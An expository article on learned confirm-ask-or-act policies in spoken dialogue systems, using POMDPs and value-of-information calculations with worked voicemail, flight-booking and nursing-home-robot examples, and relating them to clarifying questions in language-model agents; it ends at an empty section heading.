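# When to confirm, ask or act: learned policies from spoken dialogue systems to language-model agents

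## The decision: confirm, ask again or go ahead

A spoken dialogue system is a program that does things for people by talking with them. By 2010, companies widely used such systems to let callers check a bank balance, get the status of a train or book a flight by telephone. A speech recogniser turns the caller's voice into words, and a dialogue manager picks the reply. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) put the recognisers' error rate at 20–30% for anything beyond simple tasks. Because the recognised words may always be wrong, the dialogue manager has to choose at every turn whether to confirm what the caller wants, ask again, or act and risk a mistake. Around 2000, researchers began to treat this choice as a mathematical decision problem and to have programs learn how to make it. Agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks such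 as shopping or writing code from typed instructions, now face the same choice.

A caller wants to fly from Austin, but the recogniser returns "I'm flying from Boston" with a confidence score of 0.35. This score, between 0 and 1, is the recogniser's estimate of how likely it is to have heard correctly. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007), a thesis on how telephone systems recover from misunderstandings, describes a call much like this one. The dialogue manager has four possible replies.

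| Reply | What the caller hears | Cost if the city is right | Cost if the city is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Did you say Boston?" | One extra turn | One extra turn, and often another to get the right city |
| Implicit confirmation | "When do you want to leave Boston?" | Almost none, since the call moves on | The caller has to interrupt the new question to object, and may not |
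| Asking again | "Sorry, which city are you leaving from?" | One extra turn, and a correct result thrown away | One extra turn, with a fresh chance of mishearing |
| Going ahead | "Your ticket from Boston is on its way." | None | A wrong ticket |

The two kinds of confirmation differ most when the city is wrong. An explicit confirmation takes a separate turn to ask for a yes or no, and callers usually give one. Repeating the city inside the next question saves that turn, but the caller has to notice the mistake and then correct it, answer the new question, or do both. Bohus counted how often callers corrected mistakes on RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. When RoomLine explicitly confirmed a wrong value, callers corrected it 250 times out of 279. When it put the wrong value into the next question, they corrected it 111 times out of 229.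 So if a caller gives a departure time and says nothing about "Boston", that is fairly weak evidence that Boston was right.

When a system asks a question again, the second answer is as hard to recognise as the first. Williams reports that on systems AT&T had in service, the recogniser's top guess was right 92.1% of the time after a yes/no question and 77.6% of the time when callers had to name a city and state. A confirmation such as "Did you say Boston?" therefore gets a more reliable answer, but if the caller says "no", the system still has no city and has to ask again anyway.

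The harm from wrongly going ahead depends on the action. Reading out flights from the wrong city wastes a little time, while booking the wrong ticket costs money. Designers at first guessed how harmful such mistakes were, and researchers later estimated the harm of some of them from recorded calls.

### The hand-written rule

Commercial designers mostly used a threshold rule, under which the system acts if the confidence score exceeds a fixed number and otherwise asks again or rejects the input. *Spoken dialog systems as an application of POMDPs* (Williams, 2010), a set of workshop slides, gives an example from a system that connects callers to people by name. If the confidence score for the name is below 0.50, the system asks for the name again. If the score is 0.50 or more, the system confirms the name when one person in the directory matches, and tells the caller there is no such entry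 when nobody does.

In the example call, the recogniser scores "Jason Williams" at 0.43, "Jay Wilpon" at 0.05 and "Jim Wilson" at 0.01. The rule makes the system ask the caller to repeat the name. Yet the directory has only one match for Jason Williams, the second-best result scores far lower, and the system's record of the call already shows two attempts at the name. A person who could see that record would probably just ask, "Jason Williams?"

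Adding a rule for this case, and then for the next, would still leave most situations uncovered. According to Williams, a typical commercial system had about 100 pages of flowchart, which covered perhaps a thousand situations, but the number that can arise is astronomically larger. The designer picks each action by local intuition, with no overall measure of what makes a call good. The rule also discards the recogniser's second and third guesses, and the system may handle millions of calls without improving.

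Any threshold will reject some correct answers or accept some wrong ones. On AT&T's city-and-state question, the recogniser got 77.6% of answers right, but with the threshold in use, the system correctly accepted only 60.3% of answers and wrongly accepted 4.9%. A lower threshold would spare some callers from repeating themselves but let more errors through.

Hand-written rules let a designer guarantee that no money moves before the caller gives a password, and rule out silly behaviour such as opening a call with a confirmation. Williams thought it a mistake to make a program learn all this from nothing, and favoured a mixture in which people specify the acceptable actions and the program learns to choose among them.

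### Belief, policy and reward

The user goal is what the user wants done, here a flight from Austin. The system cannot observe it directly, but it can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible user goals, with perhaps 0.6 for Boston, 0.3 for Austin and the rest spread over other cities. A reward is a number the designer chooses to score each action or outcome, such as some points for the right ticket, a penalty for the wrong one and a small penalty for every question. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or each belief. The learned approach aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the call.

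A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the system knows the current state. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. To model a telephone call as an MDP, designers include in the state only what the system can observe, such as the last city recognised, its confidence score and the number of times the system has asked. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the same except that the state is hidden. The system receives noisy evidence about the state, here the recogniser's output, and has to choose actions based on its belief about what the state is.

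Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, split the hidden state into the user goal, the words the user really said, and the history of the call. If the goal stays fixed and the history is left aside, Bayes' rule updates the belief as follows:

b′(g) = η · b(g) · Σᵤ P(u | g, a) · P(o | u)

Here g is a possible user goal, b(g) is its old probability and b′(g) is its new one. The letter a stands for the system's last action, u for something the user might have said in reply, and o for what the recogniser returned. P(u | g, a) is the chance that a user with goal g would say u after action a, and P(o | u) is the chance that the recogniser would return o if the user said u. The sum runs over everything the user might have said, and η rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

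In one example from the name-dialling slides, the update changes the outcome. A directory lists ten people called Jason Williams and one called Jason Wilson. The recogniser returns "Jason" for the first name, and "Wilson" at about 0.6 and "Williams" at about 0.1 for the last name. A rule that used only the top result would confirm Jason Wilson. But callers are ten times as likely to want a Jason Williams to begin with, and after the update the belief is 0.62 for Jason Williams and 0.37 for Jason Wilson.

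Weak evidence can also add up over several turns. A system with a threshold of 0.40 discards two recognitions of "Boston" at 0.35, while a system that tracks a belief raises the probability of Boston after each one. RavenClaw, the software behind RoomLine, had a simple update that multiplied the old probabilities by the new ones and rescaled the results. With 500 possible cities, two scores of 0.35 give Boston a probability of 0.99. This is far too high because multiplication treats the two results as independent, when a recogniser can mishear the same word in the same way twice. Bohus capped the total at 0.95 and then trained a better update on recorded calls.

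Keeping several possibilities open helped systems complete more tasks. In four comparisons that Williams lists, it raised task completion from 88% to 91% for room reservations and from 65–67% to 73–84% in three tourist-information systems. Learning the policy as well helped less consistently. The tourist system that had gone from 65% to 84% completed only 75% of tasks with a learned policy, though most of the other learned policies in his list beat their baselines.

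### What an answer is worth

If the system's belief in Austin is 0.7, whether it should ask depends on how much better it would act once it had the answer. The standard way to calculate this comes from statistical decision theory. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out what a further sample of data is worth to someone about to make a decision. Howard (1966), in *Information value theory*, calculated the value of reducing any uncertainty from the probabilities and the economic stakes together.

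The value of information of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now:

VOI(q) = Σₒ P(o | b, q) · maxₐ U(a, bₒ) − maxₐ U(a, b)

U(a, b) is the expected reward of action a under belief b. The sum is over the possible answers o to question q, and bₒ is the belief after answer o. Question q is worth asking when VOI(q) exceeds the penalty for asking it.

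Suppose that only Austin and Boston are possible, and Austin has probability 0.7. The right ticket earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and the system has to issue one of them. Booking Austin now earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. The system could instead ask "Did you say Austin?". Suppose the recogniser gets one yes/no answer in ten wrong, slightly worse than AT&T's figure. If the system follows the answer, it books the right city nine times in ten and earns 8 points on average. The value of information is therefore 4 points, so the system should ask if a question loses 1 point.

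If the probability of Austin is instead 0.95, booking at once is worth 9 points. If the system asks and the recogniser returns "no", the probability of Austin is still 0.68, because the recogniser is more likely to have misheard a "yes" than the caller is to want Boston. The system would book Austin after either answer, so the question has no value, even before subtracting the penalty for asking.

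The cut-off lies between these two cases. If a question carries a 1-point penalty, asking is better as long as the belief in Austin is below 0.85. If annoyed callers raise the penalty to 3 points, the cut-off falls to 0.75. A threshold rule is therefore the right answer in this small problem, provided that someone derives the threshold from the stakes, the error rate and the penalty for asking.

Recent work on language-model agents uses the same formula. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent calculates the value of each candidate question minus a penalty for asking it. It asks the question with the highest result and stops asking when no result is above zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question cannot be worth asking if its answer would not change the agent's belief, what the user has authorised the agent to do, or the value of any later action.

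### How far ahead to look

The simplest method is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. RavenClaw did this by default, and Bohus gives an example with two scores for each reply.

| | Accept the value | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is correct | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Value is incorrect | −4 | 4 | 1 |

For each reply, the system weights the two scores by the probability that the value is correct, then picks the reply with the highest result. With these scores, it should accept the value when that probability is above about 0.71, confirm implicitly between 0.43 and 0.71, and confirm explicitly below that. The thesis instead gives thresholds of 0.8 and 0.44, which match the scores only if the two for implicit confirmation are swapped.

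This calculation covers only the current turn. The designer chose the score of 4 for explicitly confirming a wrong value to represent the trouble that confirming should save later. Williams describes such methods as POMDPs with a discount factor of 0. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. These methods avoid a lot of computation, but he notes that designers may need more trial and error to find scores that move the call towards its end.

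One-step lookahead replaces the stand-in by calculating a question's value as if the system had to act right after the answer. The formula in the Austin example worked this way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the same assumption for an assistant built on a language model.

The assumption fails when one answer can't change the action but two can. If a wrong ticket loses 90 points instead of 10 in the earlier example with 0.95 on Austin, one-step lookahead still gives the question a value of zero. It would do so however high the stakes, because no single answer would change the booking, although two "no" answers in a row would. A system that books Austin after a "yes" and asks a second time after a "no" gets the city right 98.1% of the time instead of 95%, if the recogniser's errors are independent. The improvement is worth 3.1 points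 and takes 1.14 questions on average. At 1 point per question, this policy is worthwhile, but one-step lookahead would never find it.

Planning over a whole sequence of questions does find it. The value of a belief is then the best available sum of the reward now and the discounted value of whatever belief comes next:

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(bₒ) ]

In this equation r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. V appears on both sides, so the value of asking now includes the option of asking again later. A solution assigns an action to every region of belief. For example, a voicemail system saves the message in one region, deletes it in another and asks the user in a third.

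Even a moderately sized system is far too large for any exact method. Young and colleagues put the number of states, actions and observations at more than 10¹⁰ each. Researchers got around this partly by leaving out actions that make little sense. For example, a weather service that covers N cities has 1 + 2N possible actions, since it can ask for the city, confirm any of the N, or read out the forecast for any of them. There is little sense in confirming or acting on any city except the most probable one, which leaves three actions: ask, confirm the best guess, or act on it.

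### Misheard or unsaid

The belief update contains two probabilities, each covering a different reason why a system may not know what its user wants. P(o | u) covers mishearing, as when the caller says "Austin" and the recogniser returns "Boston". P(u | g, a) covers what people leave unsaid, because users with different goals can say the same words. Someone who asks for a flight to Boston may want the cheapest fare or the earliest arrival, and even a perfect transcript would not show which.

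In early systems, the uncertainty was mostly about whether the system had heard the user correctly. These systems also had to ask for missing details, but a designer had listed those in advance. To book a flight, for example, the system asked in turn for the origin, destination, date and time. An agent that reads typed instructions receives the exact words, so the uncertainty is mostly about what they leave open. In *Value of Information*, the belief therefore covers the user's possible intents, such as the product features a shopper prefers. This division between early and recent systems is rough, since an agent that takes spoken instructions can still mishear them.

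Which reply is useful depends on whether the system misheard the request or the request left something out. Reading "Boston" back to the caller exposes a mishearing, but it doesn't reveal a preference the caller never mentioned. Asking the caller to repeat the request will probably produce the same words. The system instead needs to ask a clarifying question, which is a question about what the user meant or wants, asked before acting. It also has to work out what to ask about. Confidence scores don't help with this, because a recogniser can assign very high confidence to every word in a request that leaves out the date.

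The formula for the value of information is the same for a telephone system and a language-model agent, but the probabilities are much easier to estimate for a telephone system with a fixed list of cities. Williams says a few hundred recorded dialogues or fewer are generally enough to fit the models for such a system. An agent told to "find somewhere nice for the weekend" has no such list of goals to start from.

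## Voicemail: when to save, delete or ask

*Partially observable Markov decision processes for spoken dialog systems* (Williams and Young, 2007) introduces POMDPs with a problem that has only two user goals and is therefore small enough to solve exactly. A caller has listened to a voicemail message and wants the system to either save or delete it. At each turn, the system can save the message, delete it or ask the caller which to do. It starts with a belief of 0.65 that the caller wants to save the message and 0.35 that the caller wants to delete it. The rewards are as follows.

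| System's action | Caller wants to save | Caller wants to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | −1 | −1 |
| Save | 5 | −10 |
| Delete | −20 | 5 |

The penalty for wrongly deleting a message is twice the penalty for wrongly saving one, because the caller can delete an unwanted message later but can't recover a deleted one.

The recogniser mistakes "save" for "delete" with probability 0.2 and "delete" for "save" with probability 0.3. Williams and Young follow one dialogue in which the caller wants to save the message and the recogniser gets the first answer wrong.

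| Recogniser returns | Belief in save | System's next action |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.65 | Ask |
| "delete" | 0.347 | Ask |
| "save" | 0.586 | Ask |
| "save" | 0.791 | Save |

Each belief comes from Bayes' rule. The probability that the caller wants to save and the result is "delete" is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, and for a caller who wants to delete, it is 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. The belief in save after that result is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.245) = 0.347. Each of the next two rows applies the same calculation to the belief in the row above.

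Williams and Young's figure showing this dialogue gives 10 points for the correct save, but their table of rewards gives 5. All the arithmetic below uses the table's value, so three questions and a correct save add up to 2 points. Saving straight away would have earned 5, but the system had no way to determine that in advance, and a policy has to do well on average across all possible callers.

After one "delete" and one "save", the belief is 0.586, below the original 0.65, because "delete" is the stronger evidence. The recogniser returns it by mistake less often than it does "save". Each result multiplies the odds of save by a fixed ratio. A "save" multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a "delete" divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013), a paper from a 1991 conference, uses the same odds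 form for medical tests.

### Regions of belief

Let b be the system's belief that the user wants to save the message. Saving earns 5 with probability b and loses 10 otherwise, so its expected value is 5b − 10(1 − b) = 15b − 10. The expected value of deleting is 5(1 − b) − 20b = 5 − 25b. Each action's expected value is a straight line when plotted against b, because it is a weighted average of the action's values in the two hidden states. The lines for saving and deleting cross at b = 0.375.

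The value of a plan that includes questions, plotted against b, is also a straight line, provided that the plan fixes in advance what to do after each possible answer. Young's *Using POMDPs for Dialog Management* shows the general case for two hidden states. At each belief, the value of the best policy is the height of the highest line. As b increases, a different line becomes the highest, and the points where this happens divide the range from 0 to 1 into regions. Within each region, the system takes the first action of the plan whose line is highest.

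If the system could not ask at all, there would be just two regions, with the boundary at 0.375. Heckerman and colleagues give a formula for this kind of boundary:

p* = C / (C + B)

C is how much worse the action is than the alternative when it is wrong, and B is how much better it is when it is right. For saving, C is 5 − (−10) = 15 and B is 5 − (−20) = 25, so p* is 15/40, or 0.375. If a system had to act at once and believed with probability 0.4 that the caller wanted to save the message, it should therefore save it, even though the caller more probably wants to delete it. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, draws the same crossing lines for an email assistant deciding whether to open the user's calendar unasked, and the utilities of the four outcomes again determine the threshold.

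The option to ask adds a region between those for saving and deleting. The calculation from here on uses Williams and Young's rewards and error rates but is not in their paper. It simplifies their problem to a single message without discounting. In their version, a new message follows each save or delete, and later rewards count for less.

Suppose the system asks once and then does whatever the recogniser returns. If the caller wants to save, this plan is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1. If the caller wants to delete, it is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 1 = −0.5. Its expected value is therefore −0.5 − 0.5b, which is an almost flat line. This line crosses the delete line at b = 0.224 and the save line at b = 0.613, so with one question available, the system should delete when b is below 0.224, save when b is above 0.613, and ask in between.

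The delete region is 0.224 wide and the save region is 0.387 wide. The system must be at least 77.6% sure that the caller wants to delete the message before deleting it, but needs to be only 61.3% sure to save it. The difference comes from the penalties for mistakes, not the recogniser. If a wrong delete carried a penalty of 10, the same as a wrong save, the delete region would grow to 0.333 and be slightly larger than the save region, which would shrink to 0.296.

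### One question, then a second

The starting belief of 0.65 lies just inside the save region. Saving at once is worth 15 × 0.65 − 10 = −0.25, which is poor but far better than the −11.25 for deleting.

If the system asks one question and then has to act, there are two cases.

| Recogniser returns | Probability | Belief in save | Best action | Value of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "save" | 0.625 | 0.832 | Save | 2.48 |
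| "delete" | 0.375 | 0.347 | Delete | −3.67 |

The average is 0.625 × 2.48 − 0.375 × 3.67 = 0.175. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves −0.825, which is worse than −0.25. With one-step lookahead, the system therefore saves the message without asking.

Here an answer of "delete" would change the system's action, unlike in the earlier flight booking, where no single answer could. The question is therefore worth 0.175 − (−0.25) = 0.425 points, which is less than the 1-point penalty for asking it.

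In the second row of the table, after "delete", the belief is 0.347, which is close to the point where saving and deleting are equally bad. Either action would lose several points. If the system may ask once more, it need not act yet, and there are these two cases.

| Recogniser returns next | Probability | Belief in save | Best action | Value of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "save" | 0.473 | 0.586 | Save | −1.21 |
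| "delete" | 0.527 | 0.132 | Delete | 1.71 |

The average is now 0.327, or −0.673 after the second question's cost. That is 3 points better than deleting on the strength of one answer. So the −3.67 in the first table should have been −0.673, and the first question is worth

0.625 × 2.48 + 0.375 × (−0.673) − 1 ≈ 0.30

A system that plans two questions ahead asks a question, since 0.30 is more than −0.25. If the answer is "save", it saves the message without asking again, because an answer of "delete" to a second question would only bring the belief back to 0.586, where saving is still the better action.

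This policy deletes a message only after two "delete" answers in a row. It gets 79.5% of messages right, compared with 65% for saving everything, and wrongly deletes 2.6% of all messages. It also saves about half of the messages that callers want to delete, because a wrong deletion carries a larger penalty than a wrong save.

The benefit depends on the system's freedom to stop early. A system that always asked both questions would take the same actions, since the second answer never matters after a first answer of "save". But it would lose 2 points per message to questions instead of an average of 1.375, and its result would be −0.33, which is worse than not asking at all. A designer who compared only "never ask", "always ask once" and "always ask twice" would choose never to ask, and would miss the better policy of asking a second time only when the first answer isn't "save".

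With no limit on questions, the value at the start rises to about 0.55, and the system asks whenever its belief that the user wants to save the message is between about 0.14 and 0.75. Williams and Young's dialogue fits these boundaries, since the system asks at 0.65, 0.347 and 0.586 and saves at 0.791.

### Why one-step lookahead asks too little

A system that uses one-step lookahead repeats the calculation after every answer, so it can ask more than one question. If it had asked the first question and got "delete", it would have compared −3.67 for acting with −0.673 for asking, and it would have asked again. Its initial estimate left out this second question. Heckerman and colleagues make the same criticism of the medical systems of their time, which chose tests by one-step lookahead. They point out that the procedure assumes no further test will follow, yet allows further tests.

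In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues study a program that can run simulations before choosing a move, for instance in Go, with a fixed penalty for each simulation. The single-message voicemail problem has the same form, with questions in place of simulations. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever one-step lookahead gathers more information, the optimal policy does too. When one-step lookahead is wrong about whether to ask, it therefore stops too early, as it does in the flight booking and voicemail examples. In the voicemail problem, the one-step asking region of 0.224 to 0.613 lies entirely inside the region for unlimited questions.

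A designer can therefore trust a one-step calculation that recommends asking, but a recommendation to stop needs a further check. Hay and colleagues show that stopping is right if the one-step rule would also stop after every possible sequence of further answers. The voicemail problem fails this check at the first "delete" answer.

They also prove that the optimal policy asks, on average, no more questions than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for asking a question. A system that knew the caller's goal would always earn 5 points, 5.25 more than it would average by saving at once. Each question loses 1 point, so the average cannot exceed 5.25 questions. A single call could still run past any fixed number of turns if the answers kept contradicting each other.

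Heckerman and colleagues had little evidence about how much the one-step shortcut loses in practice, but what they had was mostly reassuring. They cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which the shortcut did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. They also cite a proof by Kalagnanam and Henrion that it is optimal when utility is linear and the evidence follows from the hypotheses without noise. A speech recogniser that gets a fifth or more of its answers wrong is far from noise-free. The voicemail numbers show that the shortcut can lose something, but they come from an invented problem, so they don't measure how often real systems would lose anything.

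Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy. If no single test is worth doing, their method ranks the tests and calculates the value of the best two together, then the best three, and so on. If any group is worth doing, the system performs the first test and starts the calculation again. This can find a pair of tests that one-step lookahead would miss. It would not help with the voicemail message, however, because it subtracts a penalty for every test in the group. Two questions together improve the result by 1.92 points but carry a penalty of 2, and larger groups do worse. The method would save the message at once, as one-step lookahead does.

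### Finding the regions exactly

Exact methods work with complete plans, which Kaelbling et al. (1998) call policy trees. A policy tree gives an action to take now and, for each possible observation, another plan to follow next. If the voicemail system can't ask questions, it has two plans, to save the message or to delete it. If it may ask up to one question, it has six: the original two, and four that ask first, because either action can follow each of the two answers. The number of plans rises to 38 with up to two questions, 1,446 with up to three and over two million with up to four.

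Only three of the six plans with at most one question are best at any belief. The others include asking and then doing the opposite of the answer. Of the 38 plans with at most two questions, only five are best at any belief. An exact method can discard the rest at each stage and build longer plans only from those it keeps. The witness algorithm that Kaelbling et al. describe avoids generating most of the useless plans. For each first action, it keeps a set of plans and searches for a belief at which some new plan would be better than every plan in the set. Such a belief is called a "witness" because it shows that the set is incomplete. When no witness remains, the set is complete for that action.

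The voicemail problem varies an example that Kaelbling et al. use to show what the resulting policies look like. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. If the agent has only one action left, it should listen unless it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. If it has two left, it should listen first whatever it believes, because opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again. The agent would then have to use its last action to listen, and would lose a point without being able to use what it heard.

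When the problem goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. The agent can do this by keeping a count, without calculating a belief. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five. In both cases the agent acts when it is about 96 or 97% sure, but this takes an average of 2.7 listens with the better hearing and about 15 with the worse.

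Larger problems need approximations. One of the simplest, which Young describes, is to work out the best action for a limited set of beliefs, then use the action for the one nearest the current belief. Near a boundary between actions, that nearest belief may be on the wrong side. For example, a voicemail system that had worked out the best action only at 0.5 and 0.8 would save at 0.7, where it should ask.

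### When mistakes are easy to undo

Suppose the voicemail system now keeps deleted messages for a month and callers can get them back with one key. The penalty for a wrong delete then falls from 20 points to 2, and the penalty for a wrong save falls from 10 to 1. The starting belief, the recogniser and the penalty for asking a question stay the same.

Saving at once is now worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.35 × 1 = 2.9. If the system asks once and follows the answer, the possible outcomes are:

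- a correct save, with probability 0.52, worth 5
- a wrong save, with probability 0.105, worth −1
- a correct delete, with probability 0.245, worth 5
- a wrong delete, with probability 0.13, worth −2

These average 3.46, or 2.46 after subtracting 1 for the question, so the system should save without asking. Allowing a second question does not change that this time, because after an answer of "delete", deleting is worth 2.57 and asking again only 2.34. The system should ask only when its belief that the user wants to save the message is between 0.378 and 0.571. Allowing a second question does not move either boundary, so a third or fourth would not either.

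One-step lookahead gives the right action here, but for a reason that has little to do with the lower stakes. It values the first question at 0.56 points, up from 0.425 when the penalties for mistakes were ten times as large. A single answer of "delete" leaves the system about 65% sure that the caller wants to delete. When a wrong delete loses 20 points, acting on that answer is only slightly better than ignoring it, so the answer seems to be worth little. For a planner that can ask again, the first question is worth more when the penalty is larger, because the planner can check a doubtful "delete" before acting on it.

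Changing the recogniser also moves the boundaries. The table below gives them for the original penalties with different numbers of questions, for two other error rates, and for the lower penalties for mistakes. The last column is the best action at the starting belief.

| Case | Questions allowed | Delete below | Save above | At 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs and recogniser | One | 0.224 | 0.613 | Save |
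| Original costs and recogniser | Up to two | 0.157 | 0.720 | Ask |
| Original costs and recogniser | No limit | 0.14 | 0.75 | Ask |
| Original costs, each word misheard 10% of the time | One | 0.104 | 0.781 | Ask |
| Original costs, each word misheard 40% of the time | One | 0.333 | 0.421 | Save |
| Cheap mistakes, original recogniser | One or more | 0.378 | 0.571 | Save |

With the better recogniser, the system should be surer before it acts, because asking gets it a more reliable answer for the same penalty. With the very poor one, a single answer is so unreliable that asking is rarely worthwhile. In the tiger problem, by contrast, the agent responds to worse hearing by listening more, because it can listen as often as it likes and the penalty for opening the wrong door is a hundred times the penalty for listening.

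At the same belief of 0.65, the best action is therefore to ask in three of the six cases and to save immediately in the other three. How certain a system should be before it acts depends on how serious each mistake is, how reliable the answers are, and whether it can ask again. As with the flight booking, a threshold rule can still carry out the best policy in each case, but a designer can't use the same confidence threshold everywhere. A rule that saved at 0.6 would be nearly right for the first row but would save too early in the second, which differs only in letting the system ask a second question. *Value of Information* similarly calls hand-tuned confidence thresholds brittle for language-model agents, because designers have to set them again for each task and each penalty for asking.

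## A nursing-home robot that asks before it moves

Around 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype nursing-home robot called Florence Nightingale, or Flo. It could tell a resident the time, go through a medication schedule, say what was on television or drive to another room. The microphone was on the robot, some distance from the speaker, and picked up background noise, so the recogniser often returned strings such as "go to the that pretty good what". *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) describes the POMDP that chose Flo's replies. It had 13 hidden states, compared with two in the voicemail problem, and the researchers tested it with real people.

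Earlier learned dialogue managers were MDPs whose state described the system's progress on its task, such as how close it was to being able to book a flight. Roy and colleagues instead defined the state as what the user wants, and Flo keeps a probability for each of the 13 possibilities.

### Goals, actions and penalties

Most of the 13 states are user goals, such as wanting the time, the listings for ABC or the robot to go to the kitchen. Two are incomplete requests, where the user wants television listings but hasn't named a channel, or wants the robot to go somewhere but hasn't said where. Flo's belief therefore covers both what it may have misheard and what the user hasn't said yet.

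Flo has 20 actions: ten carry out a request by answering or moving, and ten ask or confirm something, such as which station the user wants. In the sample conversation that Roy and colleagues print, a correct action earns 100 points and a relevant question loses 1. Most wrong actions lose about as much as a correct one earns, but a wrong movement loses more. A wrong answer is irritating, but the user can ask again at once, which is impossible if the robot has left the room at the wrong time.

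Roy and colleagues give no penalty for a wrong movement, so this example assumes 500 points. If Flo could only act or do nothing, the formula for p* from the voicemail problem would require it to be more than 50% sure before answering and more than 83% sure before moving. Because Flo can also ask a question, which loses 1 point, it should be surer than that before doing either.

*Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) compared two POMDP managers on Pearl, a later robot from the same project. The managers differed only in their penalties. One gave every action the same penalty, and the other penalised questions less than wrong movements. Over ten tasks with three users, the second made fewer errors, especially with the two users whose speech the recogniser got wrong most often. This is to be expected, because a robot gains little by asking if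 a question carries the same penalty as a trip to the wrong room.

### A best guess and its entropy

An exact solver could not finish the 13-state problem. It took 729 seconds to solve a seven-state version, while solving an MDP took 1.6 milliseconds.

Roy and colleagues used an approximation from robot navigation called the augmented MDP, which took 0.7 seconds on the small version. It replaces the full belief with two items, the most likely state and the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures overall uncertainty:

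H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) · log₂ b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s. The entropy is 0 when one state is certain, 1 when two states are equally likely, and about 3.7 when all 13 are. The planner computes the best action for each combination of most likely state and entropy.

This shows how much doubt there is but not which other requests are possible. If the planner's belief is 0.9 in NBC, the entropy is 0.47 whether the remaining 0.1 is in ABC or in a trip to the kitchen, so the planner has to treat the two cases alike. Roy and colleagues accept this because a recogniser tends to confuse similar requests. It may mistake "ABC" for "NBC", but it is unlikely to mistake a television channel for a request to fetch coffee. Still, the exact policy collected more reward than the approximate one on the seven-state version.

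Part of a conversation with a real user shows how Flo chose its actions.

| Recogniser returns | What the user wants | Entropy | Flo's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what time is it for will the" | The time | 0.490 | Tells the time |
| "what is on nbc" | NBC listings | 1.375 | Confirms the channel |
| "yes" | NBC listings | 0.062 | Reads the listings |
| "go to the that pretty good what" | The robot to go somewhere | 0.864 | Asks where |
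| "that that hello be" | The robot in the bedroom | 1.839 | Confirms the place |
| "the bedroom any i" | The robot in the bedroom | 0.194 | Goes to the bedroom |
| "the kitchen hello" | The robot in the kitchen | 1.184 | Goes to the kitchen |

No single entropy cut-off would reproduce these choices, because Flo asks where to go at 0.864 but sets off for the kitchen at 1.184. Flo presumably asks in the first case because the most likely state is a request with no destination.

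The trip to the kitchen was also fairly risky. With 13 states and an entropy of 1.184, the most likely state has a probability of at most about 0.84. Roy and colleagues conclude that their policy is overly cautious and won't commit until the state is completely certain, which seems inconsistent with this example.

### Three users

Roy and colleagues first compared the POMDP manager with an MDP manager in 100 simulated conversations. The POMDP manager averaged 230.7 points per conversation and the MDP manager 49.7. The simulator generated the user's goals and words from the same model used for the POMDP manager's planning, so the POMDP manager's probabilities were exactly right, which they would not be with a real person.

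Three people then tried both managers on the robot, in random order and without knowing which was which. They labelled each action as correct (100 points), OK (−1, for a relevant question) or wrong (−100).

| | Manager | Points per action | Errors per request | Time to fill a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | POMDP | 52.2 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| User 1 | MDP | 24.8 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| User 2 | POMDP | 37.0 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
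| User 2 | MDP | 6.2 | 0.83 | 1.86 |
| User 3 | POMDP | 49.7 | 0.18 | 1.63 |
| User 3 | MDP | 45.0 | 0.36 | 1.42 |

The recogniser did worst with user 2 and much better with user 3. With user 3, the two managers earned similar rewards in similar amounts of time. With user 2, the POMDP manager took about a third longer than the MDP manager and made an eighth as many errors. Nobody had to change a setting between users, because unclear speech left the belief more spread out and the policy then asked more questions.

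Roy and colleagues call this test preliminary, not a rigorous demonstration. Larger comparisons came later, with a ticket-buying task. The scoring also favoured a manager that asks. The manager lost 1 point for each relevant question, however much it annoyed the user, so the test could not show whether these users would have preferred fewer questions and a few more mistakes.

Pineau and colleagues report the same pattern for three users of Pearl with good, average and poor recognition. Their sample conversation is the one from 2000 with "Pearl" in place of "Flo", so this may not be independent evidence. They also took Pearl to a retirement community near Pittsburgh, where it reminded six elderly residents of appointments and led them to those appointments in 12 trials. It completed every trial, although one resident told it that she didn't need a guide. The trials tested the whole robot,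 with no MDP manager for comparison. The team had also given the touch screen a larger role after trouble with the speech recogniser in earlier trials, so these trials show little about how well spoken questions worked.

### Asking what it should have done

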